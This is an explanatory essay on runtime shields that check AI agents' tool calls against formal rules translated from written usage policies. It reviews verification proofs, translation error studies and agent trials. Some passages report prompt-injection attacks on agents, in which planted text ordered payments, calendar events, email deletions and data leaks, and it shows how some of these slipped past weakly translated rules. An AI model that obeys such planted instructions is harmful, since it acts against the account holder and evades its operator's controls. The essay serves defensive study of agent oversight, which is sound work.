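# Whether a shield verified against a mistranslated usage policy gives meaningful safety assurance

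## From a written usage policy to a verified shield

An AI agent is a program in which a language model picks actions and software tools carry them out, such as looking up a booking, changing an order or paying out a refund. The company that runs the agent usually has a usage policy, a document in ordinary prose on what the agent may and may not do. Language models follow these policies unreliably, and an attacker can steer a model away from them by planting instructions in text that it reads. One remedy is a shield, a separate program that checks every action the agent proposes and blocks those that the rules forbid before the tools carry them out. A shield is small and deterministic compared with a language model, so its makers can prove theorems about how it behaves.

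A program cannot enforce prose, so a person or a language model must first translate the usage policy into rules that a machine can evaluate. This translation is called autoformalization when a machine does it, and the resulting rules are the formal policy, or specification. Proofs about shields take the formal policy as given. If the translation is wrong, the proofs are about the wrong rules, and their value is open to question.

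### The chain in two working systems

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) covers every step from written policy to verified shield for customer-service agents. It starts with the written policies from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents for a shop, an airline and a telecom company must follow a policy while using tools. A language model drafted formal rules from the policy text in Lean, a programming language and proof checker, and the researchers corrected the drafts by hand. The final version has 45 rules for 43 tools, in 583 lines.

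When the agent proposes an action, the shield intercepts it and treats it as untrusted, so a statement in the model's output that the customer has agreed cannot satisfy a rule. An adapter reads the company's database and derives the facts that the rules need, such as whether the order belongs to this customer. The shield then applies three types of rule: a permit makes a class of actions available to the agent, a requirement adds a condition, and a forbid blocks an action. The shield allows the action only if at least one permit covers it, every applicable requirement holds, no forbid applies, and the shield could read every fact it needed.

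AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a similar arrangement. According to AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, an administrator describes in plain English which tools the agent may use and when, a language model translates the description into Cedar (AWS's language for access rules), and a gateway checks each tool call against the resulting rules. The user guide, AWS's *Writing policies in natural language*, gives a one-line example of letting the user "refund-agent" process refunds when the amount is below $500. The Cedar version permits the refund if the user has a username, the username is "refund-agent", and the amount is under 500. Anyone can check a translation this short by eye, but most usage policies are longer.

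### Where shields come from

The computer scientist Roderick Bloem and others proposed attaching a shield to a system to enforce safety properties as it runs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted the proposal to reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The aim was to keep the learner safe while it was still making mistakes.

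Alshiekh and colleagues build their shield from two inputs. One is a safety specification in temporal logic, a logic with operators such as "always" and "at the next step", and the other is an abstraction, a coarse model of how the environment can behave. From these, an algorithm sets up a game in which the environment determines what happens and the system chooses actions. It then finds the states from which the system can stay safe whatever the environment does. The shield allows exactly those actions that keep the system within this set of states. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield enforces the specification and interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if some environment that fits the abstraction could turn that action into a violation.

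Their example is a hot-water tank. It holds 100 litres, an open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield refuses to open the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds at full flow add 6 litres and the specification requires the level to stay under 100. If a plumber fits a wider pipe that delivers 3 litres a second, the shield will still let the valve open at 93 litres, and the tank will overflow. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the game counts any run in which the environment departs from the abstraction as a win for the shield.

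The guarantee therefore depends on a specification and a model of the world that somebody supplied. For the tank this is a minor worry because the specification is four short clauses, although even there the formula forbids filling the tank to exactly 100 litres, which would not make it overflow. For an agent, the source is a company handbook or a regulation whose writers did not have logic in mind. *SHIELDAGENT* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) uses the language model GPT-4o to extract rules from such documents and restate them in temporal logic. The paper acknowledges that the extracted rules may not fully capture the original constraints, and it has the same model refine them in rounds, with optional human review at the end. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, calls it the translation problem when the output is valid syntax with the wrong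 meaning. The survey attributes the false assurance that formal methods can give about agents to this problem.

### A refund rule and three mistranslations

Take an airline whose usage policy has this rule: the agent may refund a booking only if the customer has flown no leg of the trip and the booking is under 24 hours old, or the airline cancelled, or the customer is insured. The airline means the condition about flown legs to cover all three alternatives. In logical form:

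not Flown and (Within24h or AirlineCancelled or Insured)

The English is already ambiguous. A reader could apply "has flown no leg" only to the 24-hour condition, which would let an insured customer fly out and still get the fare back. AWS's guide warns against this structure, "Allow when A or B and C", and advises authors to add brackets.

Three wrong translations are enough for most of what follows.

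- **U** drops the condition about flown legs: Within24h or AirlineCancelled or Insured.
- **O** turns insurance from one alternative into a requirement: not Flown and Insured.
- **M** makes both mistakes, and only insurance is left: Insured.

| Customer | Usage policy | U | O | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No leg flown, booked three hours ago, uninsured | refund | refund | block | block |
| No leg flown, booked last month, insured | refund | refund | refund | refund |
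| Outbound leg flown, booked last month, insured | block | refund | block | refund |
| Outbound leg flown, airline cancelled the return, uninsured | block | refund | block | block |

In U, the formal policy has an under-restrictive error, meaning it allows an action that the usage policy forbids. In O, it has an over-restrictive error, meaning it forbids an action that the usage policy allows. In M, it has both errors, for different customers.

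The four facts in the rule can combine in 16 ways, and the correct formula allows a refund in 7 of them. U allows those 7 and 7 more. O allows only 4, all among the correct 7. M allows 8, including 4 for customers who have already flown, and refuses 3 of the 7 legitimate cases. If all the combinations were equally common, an airline that tracked only the total number of refunds would notice little wrong with M. But in practice they won't be equally common, and the harm from each error depends on how often the affected combinations occur.

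A formal policy can also depart from the usage policy deliberately. Sankar and colleagues formalised only the clauses that a check on tool calls can enforce, and they made two of their rules stricter than the benchmark's text. The rule language may also force a departure. AWS's *Temporal policies* explains that standard Cedar rules consider only the current request, and AWS has a separate language, Dogwood, for conditions on what happened earlier in the session. A translator using standard Cedar must therefore either omit a clause such as "only after the customer has confirmed" or get other code to supply the history. Omitting a clause deliberately lets through the same actions as omitting it by mistake.

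### Three results that go by the name "verified"

An enforcement proof shows that the shield obeys the formal policy. Sankar and colleagues, for example, prove in Lean that every call their shield allows satisfies the formal policy. The theorem still holds when that policy is U. The insured customer who has flown out gets a refund, which is consistent with the theorem because the refund satisfies U.

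An invariant proof shows that the formal policy itself has a further property its authors have stated. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), for example, lets policy authors prove that no permitted sequence of actions gives an agent secret data. For the airline, the invariant might be that nobody gets a refund after flying a leg. U and M would fail that test, which is useful, but O would pass it, and so would a policy that refuses every refund. Somebody also has to think of the invariant and write it in logic, and a translator who overlooked flown legs when writing the rule may well overlook them again.

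A form check shows that the rules are well formed and can have some effect. AWS first checks that each rule refers to tools and parameters that exist. It then turns the rules into mathematical formulas and looks for rules that allow everything, allow nothing or contradict each other. In AWS's example, the author of a refund rule wrote "and" instead of "or", so the rule covers only customers who are both "Gold" and "Platinum". No customer can be both, so the rule can never allow a refund, and the analysis detects this.

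Luck played a large part in that catch. A customer can be insured and have booked within the last 24 hours, so the same slip between those two conditions would leave a rule that applies to some customers, but too few, and the check would pass it. U, O and M all pass, since each allows some refunds and refuses others. AWS describes its analysis as finding policies that are "overly permissive" or "overly restrictive". In its examples of single rules, those terms mean allowing every request of some type or none, not departing from what the author wanted. Customers can also switch this analysis off, because one of the two validation modes that AWS documents requires a policy to pass only the check on tools and parameters.

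AWS's tool can also compare two versions of a formal policy and report, for example, that the new one is more permissive. Given the correct refund formula and U, it should flag U. But both versions have to be in Cedar, and an airline that already had the correct formula in Cedar would use it instead of U.

None of the three results compares the formal policy with the written one, because a proof relates one formal object to another and the usage policy is written in English. Some authors also use "verification" more loosely. Chen and colleagues describe their system as running "formal verification", but it attaches learned weights to its rules, partly because some of the rules may be inaccurate, and allows an action when a probability score clears a threshold. The system can therefore allow an action that breaks a correct rule if other rules outweigh that rule.

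### Bad refunds with a correct translation

Even if the airline has the right formula in place, an improper refund can still go out in at least three ways.

The usage policy may have a policy gap, meaning that the policy itself allows a harmful action. For example, the airline's rule doesn't restrict where a refund is sent, so a thief who takes over an insured customer's account can request the refund on his own gift card and still meet every condition. Even a perfect translation of the rule would allow that refund. Checking the formal policy against the usage policy would not reveal the gap, and fixing it requires rewriting the usage policy.

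The shield may also work from wrong facts. If the airline's departure records reach the database an hour late, Flown is false for a passenger who is already in the air. How far a fact can be trusted depends largely on where it comes from. In AWS's discount example, the customer's tier comes from a signed login token, which the model cannot alter, while the order quantity comes from the model's own tool call. The rule can restrict that quantity to permitted values, but it cannot ensure that the quantity is correct. Tether has to infer its facts because it guards agents that run arbitrary commands on a computer. It monitors what each command does to files and the network, and it infers cautiously. If a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats data as having passed between them.

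Finally, the action may never reach the shield. AWS's gateway checks only the traffic that the company routes through it. LEANGUARD checks tool calls but not the text of the agent's replies, so an airline agent behind it could still promise a refund in the chat.

Sankar and colleagues state explicitly that their guarantee is relative to the formal policy, whose errors and omissions the proofs do not catch. This relative guarantee also depends on the adapter reporting the facts faithfully and every call that matters passing through the shield. Sistla and colleagues list what must work correctly for Tether's guarantee to hold: the operating system's kernel, the tracing layer, the file overlay, the network proxy, the step that infers actions, and Lean's own checker, compiler and runtime. The formal policy is not on that list, although a mistake in it can let a forbidden action through, just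 as a fault in the proxy can.

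## How often translations of written rules are wrong

The value of a proof about a shield depends partly on how often the formal policy is wrong. Several research groups have measured translation on its own, without running an agent or a shield. They give a language model a written rule and judge whether the formula it returns means the same thing.

Models that translate text into temporal logic or a planning language usually get the syntax right but often get the meaning wrong. Dantas and colleagues report in their survey that leading models write syntactically valid temporal logic more than 90% of the time. For meaning, they cite the Planetarium benchmark, in which a model translates the description of a planning task into PDDL, a language for stating a task's objects, starting position and goal. GPT-4o wrote valid PDDL in 96.1% of cases, but its meaning was correct in only 24.8%, based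 on an automatic comparison with reference answers. The best model with special training got the meaning right in 34.2% of cases.

That would make two thirds to three quarters of translations wrong, but the figure is weak evidence about shields. Dantas and colleagues give it their lowest grade of certainty, which means further studies would probably produce a substantially different number. It comes from one benchmark, GPT-4o is now an old model, and a planning task describes a situation, whereas a usage policy lays down rules.

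### Requirements turned into temporal logic

Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, tested newer models and read every formula themselves. They chose 15 requirements that involve time from seven software requirements documents. They gave six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, two worked examples and had each model translate every requirement five times in separate sessions, which produced 450 formulas. They accepted any formula that captured the requirement, even if it differed from their own version. By their scores, about 114 of the 450 formulas were wrong, or one in four. GPT-5.2 had the lowest error rate, at 17%, and GPT-5-mini had the highest, at 37%.

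They also counted the errors by type. Some formulas had several errors, so the counts add up to 137. The right-hand column below is an inference from their descriptions of the types.

| Error | Count | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the requirement is missing | 32 | depends on the part |
| A basic proposition is badly formulated | 29 | depends on the case |
| The formula can be true when the requirement is violated | 23 | under-restrictive |
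| An expected temporal operator is missing | 18 | depends on the operator |
| The model defined propositions and never used them | 12 | unclear |
| A proposition has a negative built into it | 8 | none by itself |
| The formula contains an implication that the requirement lacks | 7 | usually over-restrictive |
| The model misused an operator | 6 | depends on the case |
| The syntax is invalid | 2 | none, as the formula won't run |

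Two of the 15 requirements account for about 47 of the 114 wrong formulas, and both are about who may do what. One makes a manual override available except during two named conditions. Models typically wrote that if neither condition holds, the override is permitted. A system can satisfy that formula and still permit the override when one of the conditions holds, which is easy to miss. The other requirement lets only the person who started a call talk and everyone else only listen. Models often covered one role and left out the other. Asking again didn't help much, since four of the six models failed on the override in all five attempts, and three failed on the call in all five.

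Neither requirement is long or intricate. All six models were right on every attempt at a requirement that the researchers had rated as hard, which was about retrying a failed setup until one of several things happens. Newcomb and Ochoa conclude that models do well when each phrase maps onto an operator, and badly when the text calls for reasoning about permission, exclusion or roles. Usage policies consist largely of permissions, exclusions and roles, so models may do worse at translating them for shields than the average of one in four suggests.

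However, the override mistake would often be harmless in a shield. LEANGUARD blocks any call that no permit covers, so a permit that reads "if neither condition holds, allow the override" is enough. When either condition holds, the permit doesn't apply and LEANGUARD blocks the call. The same misreading makes a temporal logic rule under-restrictive, but in a permit language it isn't an error unless another permit covers the call. Error rates for one formal language therefore don't transfer directly to another.

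### A misread "unless"

Requirements from working engineers can be harder still to translate. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, collected 112 requirements from two spacecraft systems, one that finds the sun and one that manages propulsion. Pairs of experts wrote reference formulas in temporal logic, and a senior engineer reviewed them. Two experts then compared each machine translation with the reference. Given only an instruction to translate, GPT-4o got 63 of the 112 wrong (56%) and DeepSeek-V3 got 65% wrong. GPT-4o had identified 98.5% of the basic facts in the requirements, so its errors came mainly from combining them incorrectly.

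In one of these requirements, a navigation system running on two modules must average their angles "unless" it switches to a single module or the GPS signal returns. The experts read this as a duty that, once triggered, lasts until one of those events. GPT-4o turned the two events into conditions to check at every moment. If the two-module mode ends for another reason, only the experts' formula still requires the average, so GPT-4o's error is under-restrictive. In another requirement, the output "will be set" to one of four computations. The experts took this to mean "eventually", but GPT-4o left that out and required the output at once, which is over-restrictive.

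The experts' own formula for "unless" is stricter than the English. Its "until" operator requires the ending event to occur, so a system that stayed on two modules forever, with no GPS, would violate the formula even though the English doesn't forbid this. Any error rate in these studies measures disagreement with someone's reading of the text, and that reading can also be wrong.

Ma and colleagues got much better results by having the model first break each sentence into a tree of nested clauses, then using fixed rules to build the formula from the tree. This method got 13 of the 112 wrong. They attributed the remaining errors to vague wording. For example, the model translated "as soon as possible" as "eventually" where they wanted "at the next step", so the formula was again under-restrictive.

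Tests on simpler text are a poor guide to such documents. NL2TL, an earlier method that Ma and colleagues ran for comparison, scored about 96% on three academic benchmarks and 65% on the spacecraft requirements. The scoring differed somewhat, but the spacecraft requirements were also more complex, with two or more layers of nesting in 63% of sentences, compared with 10% in the academic sets. The airline's refund rule, which has alternatives inside a condition, is more like the spacecraft requirements.

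### Which way a lost clause pushes

The most common error in Newcomb and Ochoa's count, a missing part of the requirement, has no fixed direction. Take the refund rule again:

not Flown and (Within24h or AirlineCancelled or Insured)

Leaving out a condition joined by "and" has the same effect as assuming that it always holds, as in the mistranslation U, which leaves out "not Flown". If the translation leaves out an alternative joined by "or", the effect is the same as assuming that it never holds. For example, without "AirlineCancelled", 6 combinations earn a refund instead of 7, and the shield refuses a refund to a customer who booked last month, has not flown, has no insurance, and has just had the flight cancelled.

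Both effects reverse when the rule is a prohibition, because widening a prohibition narrows what the agent may do. The effect of an exception likewise depends on whether it qualifies a permission or a prohibition.

| What the translator drops | Example (dropped words in italics) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A condition on a permission | Refund insured customers *if they have flown no leg* | under-restrictive |
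| An alternative in a permission | Refund if the customer is insured *or the airline cancelled* | over-restrictive |
| An exception to a permission | Refund insured customers, *except on group fares* | under-restrictive |
| A condition on a prohibition | No refund on sale fares *after 24 hours* | over-restrictive |
| An alternative in a prohibition | No refund to a new card *or a gift card* | under-restrictive |
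| An exception to a prohibition | No refund once a leg is flown, *unless the airline cancels the return* | over-restrictive |

A translation that drops part of a duty's trigger makes the duty apply more often, while one that drops part of what the duty requires makes it easier to satisfy. *U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the second error. Its system checks plans for holidays, recipes and weddings against rules that users type in. One user wanted the cook to get at least one snack during the cooking. The formula should have required a moment when cooking is under way and somebody hands over a snack. The model, a small LLaMA fine-tuned for translation, kept only the snack, so a snack after dinner would satisfy the formula.

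Lee and colleagues checked 36 such rules against formulas that one of them wrote and another reviewed. Four translations had lost a logical operator, and 13 had the wrong name for a fact. Their reported accuracy of 83.12% is the average similarity between the text of each translation and that of its reference formula, so it is a poor measure of how many rules were right. Deleting the word "not" from the airline's formula leaves a string about 93% identical to the original, but the new rule refunds only customers who have already flown.

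### Specifications that copy the fault

In the studies so far, models were given only the written rule. In practice, they may also be given the software that the rule is supposed to govern. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when that software is faulty in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* They took 903 incorrect C programs submitted to programming contests and gave GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-pro each program with its problem statement, without warning that the program was wrong. The models had to write a specification in ACSL, a language for stating what a C program must do. A verifier then tried to prove that the program met the specification. Because the program is incorrect, the proof must fail if the specification is faithful to the problem statement.

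Wang and colleagues ran up to 40 test cases against each specification and classified it by which runs it accepted. They had set the classification thresholds by comparing results with human labels on 150 specifications, and the agreement was only moderate. Of the models' 2,709 attempts, 1,730 were valid ACSL and 676 counted as faithful, which is a quarter of all attempts and 39% of the valid ones. The true share may be higher, because the method could not classify another 501, most of them long specifications from GPT-5.5.

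In 185 cases the faulty program passed verification. Wang and colleagues class 74 of these specifications as weak, meaning too loose to expose the bug (an under-restrictive error), and 111 as misled, meaning that they described what the program did instead of what the problem asked for. A misled specification resembles the mistranslation M, because it accepts the program's wrong answer and can reject the right one. Another 368 specifications failed verification but were still inaccurate. By the study's criterion, each accepted at least 60% of the test runs in which the program gave a wrong answer. These specifications were also too permissive, and the proof failed for some other reason.

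The failed proofs also make the overall figure look better than it should. With complicated programs, the verifier often cannot complete a proof whatever the specification, so a permissive specification may not be counted as a false pass. The 185 false passes are 11% of the valid specifications overall, but the share is 60 of 210, or 29%, for the simplest programs, which have no branches or loops and are closer to refund rules.

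The experiment applies to shields only by analogy, but the analogy seems fair. Suppose the airline gives the model its handbook and the code of its present refund tool, which already pays insured customers who have flown. The model may then copy that behaviour into the formal policy, and the shield would pass every test that compares it with the old tool. In the experiment, Wang and colleagues switched off the models' extended reasoning, which probably hurt the results. But contest problems are, as they point out, more precise than company documents, and that precision should have helped.

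### What Amazon's 99% counts

AWS reports a far better number for a related product, Automated Reasoning checks, which extracts logical rules from a document the customer uploads and tests a model's answers against those rules. *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) gives the number as "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses", and *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeats the "up to 99%".

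The 99% figure measures a model's answers rather than translated rules, and "up to" makes it a best case. As with an enforcement proof, the checks can apply the extracted rules correctly even when those rules contain U. According to its user guide, AWS measures translation separately in a fidelity report, which scores each extracted policy for coverage and accuracy against the source document and links every rule to the statements behind it. Each report covers only one customer's policy, so the 99% figure can't replace its scores.

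### From error rates to a usage policy

None of the studies above measured the translation of a company's usage policy into a shield's rules, and it's hard to say whether the error rate would be higher or lower than in those studies. Many rules in a usage policy need no temporal operators, which removes one source of error. But Ma and colleagues excluded requirements with explicit time limits because their logic cannot express them, so they would have excluded the airline's 24-hour clause. Companies also write their policies for employees, who can fill gaps with common sense, while an engineer writing a requirement expects somebody to build from it.

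Work on access-control policies, which say who may use which cloud resource, is closer in subject. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, find that models explain such policies fluently but cannot reason about their meaning precisely enough to be relied on, even when working from their own explanations. So a simpler rule language probably doesn't remove the problem.

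Even a low error rate per rule can leave a policy with many rules more likely than not to contain a mistake. LEANGUARD has 45 rules. If each had a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that all 45 were right would be about 10%. At 1% it would be about 64%, and at 25% it would be practically zero. These figures are only illustrative, because one misunderstood term can make several rules wrong, so real errors aren't independent, and because people corrected LEANGUARD's rules by hand.

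A mistake in the policy also doesn't always cause harm. Losing "AirlineCancelled" affects one of the 16 combinations of facts. On most days it may affect nobody, but after a storm it could block hundreds of customers in an afternoon. U costs the airline money only when the agent proposes an improper refund, and an agent that has the usage policy in its instructions will sometimes refuse to propose one. How often it does so anyway depends on the agent and on the customers who try to persuade it, and measuring that requires running an agent behind a shield whose rules are wrong.

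## Trials of shields whose formal policy is incomplete or wrong

Three research groups have run agents behind shields and reported two types of figures. The first type counts actions that the shield's own formal policy forbids. A working shield reduces this count to zero whatever the formal policy contains, so the count gives no evidence about the translation. The second type compares the agent's actions with the written policy, a separate set of rules, or the outcome that a benchmark expects, so it can reveal a translation error.

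### LEANGUARD: no forbidden calls, but flagged conversations

LEANGUARD's enforcement theorem guarantees that every call the shield allows satisfies the formal policy, for any formal policy in its rule language. How closely agents behind the shield follow the written policy has to be measured in a trial. Sankar and colleagues ran one with five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on 278 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench. Each model attempted each task once without a shield, once with a shield that only reported blocked calls, and once with a shield that also named the broken rule and gave a hint. They counted breaches of the formal policy by checking the executed calls against it, and breaches of the written policy by having the largest of the five models judge the same calls.

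| Condition | Conversations with an executed call that the formal policy forbids | Conversations that the judge flags under the written policy |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | at least 28 of 1,390 (2.0%) | 131 of 1,346 (9.7%) |
| Shield, bare refusal | 0 | 75 of 1,346 (5.6%) |
| Shield, refusal with rule and hint | 0 | 88 of 1,349 (6.5%) |

The zeros hold by construction, as Sankar and colleagues point out. They also applied the first count to two rival guards, ToolSafe and Progent, which left forbidden calls in 1.6% and 2.6% of conversations. But the count uses LEANGUARD's rules, which neither rival was enforcing, so it measures how closely each guard's decisions match LEANGUARD's and doesn't rank the three by how well they follow the written policy.

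The fall from 9.7% to 5.6% is better evidence, since the judge worked from the written policy. It suggests that the formal policy captures much of what the usage policy requires. But the reasons for the flags show that the remaining 5.6% is not a rate of translation errors. The judge flagged 182 calls across the two conditions with a shield.

| What the judge objected to | Calls | Does the formal policy have a rule on it? |
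|---|---|---|
| The customer had not agreed, although the shield had a recorded confirmation | 71 | yes |
| The action was improper, on facts that the judge could not see | 37 | yes |
| The agent transferred the customer to a human | 23 | no |
| The customer had not agreed to an action for which the shield requires no confirmation | 18 | no |
| The agent handled the customer's requests in the wrong order | 23 | no, and the written policy has none either |
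| Other | 5 | no |
| The call only read data | 5 | not applicable |

At most 46 of the 182 calls, about a quarter, involve clauses that the formal policy left out. These are the transfers, the unconfirmed actions and the "other" calls. Many of the rest look like mistakes by the judge, which read only the dialogue. For example, it flagged cases where the shield let an agent switch on roaming for customers whose lines were abroad according to the system's records. The judge was also one of the models under test, so it was grading its own conversations.

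However, this breakdown would hide a mistranslated rule. Sankar and colleagues sorted the flags automatically, by the action and by whether the formal policy had a rule about it. If the rule exists but is wrong, a correct flag is counted in one of the first two rows, among the judge's apparent mistakes. Under mistranslation U from the airline example, the judge might flag a refund for a customer who had already flown. Because the formal policy has a refund rule, the sorting would count this flag as a disagreement about facts.

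Some of the 71 disputes about consent arose instead from errors in simulating the customer's confirmation. The benchmark has no screen on which a customer can press "confirm", so another language model read the dialogue and simulated that step. An audit of the flagged conversations found mistakes by that model, such as an approval that left out the customer's limit on the payment. The theorem covers whether a confirmation exists and whether the agent has already used it, but not whether the customer gave it.

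Sankar and colleagues also made two of the trial's rules stricter than the written policy. These rules alone stopped 164 calls, about a tenth of the calls the shield blocked. Most of the 164 broke the rule that lets the agent modify a shop order only once. With bare refusals, the share of shop tasks completed fell from 73.9% to 65.3%, while the airline and telecom shares changed by less than one percentage point. The order rule may explain part of the drop in shop tasks, but the paper reports no run without it.

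According to the paper's limitations section, all the experiments used one family of models, tasks in English and simulated customers. Each model attempted each task only once per condition, so small differences between conditions may be due to chance.

### NOMOS: rules that could not work

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) tested a shield whose rules a language model had extracted with much less human correction. The paper is a preprint from a company, Corners, which has not released its software, so outsiders can read the enforced rules and the audit files but cannot rerun the shield. The paper also gives no proof that the shield enforces its rules. Its "static verification" checks the form of the rules, as AWS does for Cedar rules.

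People first write a list of conditions that the shield can evaluate, such as "the user has confirmed". A 26-billion-parameter model then reads the usage policy five times and proposes rules that attach these conditions to tools. Ordinary code checks each proposal against the tools' names and arguments, and the system keeps the rules proposed in a majority of the five readings. For τ²-bench, this produced 10 airline rules and 5 shop rules.

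Many of the raw proposals could not have worked. The code found structural defects in 29 of 79 airline proposals (36.7%) and 7 of 53 shop proposals (13.2%). The shop's usage policy tells the agent to establish the customer's identity at the start of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the agent had done so. That included the two lookup tools the agent needed to identify the customer, so no conversation could have got past the first step. Another proposal required the customer's approval for eight airline tools that only look things up or calculate.

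A stronger commercial model made similar mistakes. One of its airline rules blocked all 14 tools until the agent had authenticated the customer, but the system had no tool for authenticating customers. When Yu and colleagues switched off all the checks on a separate batch of proposals, 8 of the 14 resulting airline rules and 3 of the 5 shop rules could not work.

A company would notice most of these errors on the first day, because the agent would stop working. The same kind of error is harder to notice in a prohibition. Yu and colleagues also used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the emails, files and web pages that an agent reads. For its Slack tasks, the model produced a rule against sending anything to a recipient unknown to the user. The rule checked an argument called "recipient", but the tools for posting to a channel or inviting a member have no such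 argument, so the condition was never true for them and the shield let every call to them through.

Attacks succeeded in 15 of 105 trials with this rule in place, and in none after a check found the mismatch and repaired the rule. The two formal policies were otherwise identical, so this is close to a controlled experiment on a single translation error. However, the new rule covers more than the clause it came from, and the repair reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 57.1% to 14.3%.

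### Replaying old conversations

A form check cannot find a well-formed rule that means the wrong thing. To find such rules, Yu and colleagues take recorded conversations in which an agent without a shield completed its task, and compute how often each rule would have blocked a call. A good rule should rarely block anything in these conversations, so they flag any rule that would have blocked at least 90% of the calls to any one tool.

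The test caught one serious error during development. A telecom company's policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The model's rule blocked payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time the agent should send them. It would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in the successful conversations. The same condition applied to the tool that reactivates a phone line, where it was correct and blocked none of 44 calls. So the company could remove the rule from the payment request tool and keep it on the other.

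Smaller over-restrictive errors can stay under the 90% threshold. The airline's policy bars passengers from modifying basic economy flights, and the model attached this prohibition to the tool that changes reservations. But the agent also uses that tool to upgrade the cabin, which the policy allows even for basic economy. The test did not flag the rule. Yu and colleagues found the error only when they had a second model review individual refusals and compared its verdicts with the records. They confirmed four wrongly refused upgrades.

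The test cannot detect under-restrictive errors because it measures only what a rule blocks. Mistranslation U allows every refund that the correct rule allows, so it would get a perfect score. Mistranslation O, which makes insurance compulsory, would probably pass too, unless nearly all the successful refunds in the recordings went to uninsured customers.

### What the reference rules counted

To measure compliance, Yu and colleagues wrote reference rules by hand, 16 for the airline and 11 for the shop, separate from the rules the shield enforced. They checked every executed call that could change data against the reference rules.

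| Domain | Violations without the shield | Violations with the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 234 of 353 calls (66.3%) | 3 of 116 calls (2.6%) |
| Shop | 188 of 611 calls (30.8%) | 40 of 582 calls (6.9%) |

With the shield, the airline agent made only a third as many changes, so part of the improvement could in principle have come from doing less. But it also completed more tasks (47.6% against 39.2%), so most of what the shield prevented was not useful work. In the shop, the number of changes was about the same with and without the shield.

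The size of the improvement depends on how one reads the clause in both written policies that requires the customer's confirmation before a change. The reference rules require a new "yes" for every change, but the clause could also mean that a single "yes" covers a list of changes the agent has announced. On that reading, the violation rates without the shield are 36.8% for the airline and 13.6% for the shop, roughly half as high as under the reference rules. With the shield, they are 2.6% and 5.3%.

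Reference rules are also translated from the usage policy, and they can be incomplete too. The first version for the shop had nine rules and gave a violation rate of 3.3% behind the shield. An audit of 160 calls then found violations of two clauses that the reference rules had not properly encoded. One restricts where a refund may go, and the other bars exchanging an item for itself. Adding two rules raised the measured rate to 6.9%, although neither the shield nor the agent's behaviour had changed. The shield had no rule for either clause, so the first count had missed the same violations as the shield. A rate of 0% from a reference set that covers only part of a usage policy could also have missed violations.

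Both the reference rules and the shield wrongly treat a cabin upgrade as a forbidden modification of a basic economy flight. When Yu and colleagues compared the two rule sets on the unguarded airline conversations, the reference rules agreed with all 228 of the shield's refusals, including the wrong ones. Agreement between two formal policies therefore doesn't rule out a shared mistranslation. The effect on the headline rate is small, since only 10 of the 234 unguarded violations were cabin changes that broke no other rule.

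The two research groups may also have interpreted the shop policy differently. Yu and colleagues say it permits one modification per order, which is close to the rule that Sankar and colleagues classify as stricter than the text.

### Where the remaining violations came from

The 43 violations that remained behind the NOMOS shield can nearly all be traced to something missing from the formal policy:

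- 21 shop violations fall under the two clauses on refund destinations and same-item exchanges.
- 13 shop violations arose because the confirmation rule did not cover the tool that changes a customer's address. Nine were calls to that tool, and four were later changes on the same approval.
- 5 shop violations fall under a clause that requires the agent to look up an order first, for which the shield had no rule.
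- 3 airline violations concern baggage charges.

These 42 are under-restrictive errors, mostly whole clauses that the translation left out. The compiler had produced candidate rules from only 6 of the 8 sections of the airline's policy and 8 of the 12 sections of the shop's. The list could not include gaps in the written policies themselves, because the reference rules also come from those policies and allow whatever they allow.

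The last violation is of another type, because the shield allowed a change to an order that its own rules refuse when the conversation is replayed. Either the running shield had different facts or its software did not apply the rule correctly. An enforcement proof rules out the second possibility. LEANGUARD has such a proof, and when Sankar and colleagues replayed its 7,720 decisions, every one came out the same. So the proof removes one source of failure, though a much smaller one in these trials than missing rules.

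### Weak translations and policy gaps under attack

Attack trials can reveal policy gaps because they check whether something harmful happened. AgentDojo has no usage policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote a one-page policy for each of its four settings. The attacks had already been published by then, which favours the shield. In the banking tasks, attacks succeeded in 46.5% of 288 trials without the shield and in none with it. The agent still tried to make the attacker's call in 122 of the shielded trials, and the shield blocked it every time.

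The zero counts only attacks that achieved the goal set by the benchmark. Other harmful actions went through, here and in the other settings.

| What went through | What the written policy says | What the shield checked | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments that planted text had ordered, sent to people already in the account's history | No change that the account holder did not ask for | Whether the payee was known | weak translation |
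| A calendar event that planted text had ordered | Only events whose title and participants the user requested | Whether the user had asked for any change at all | weak translation |
| Deletion of 37 of the user's emails | The clause depends on whether the assistant itself had sent the email | Whether the user had asked for any change at all | weak translation |
| An email with passport and card numbers, to an address that the user had named in the request | No such details to addresses that the user did not name | Whether the user had named the address | policy gap |

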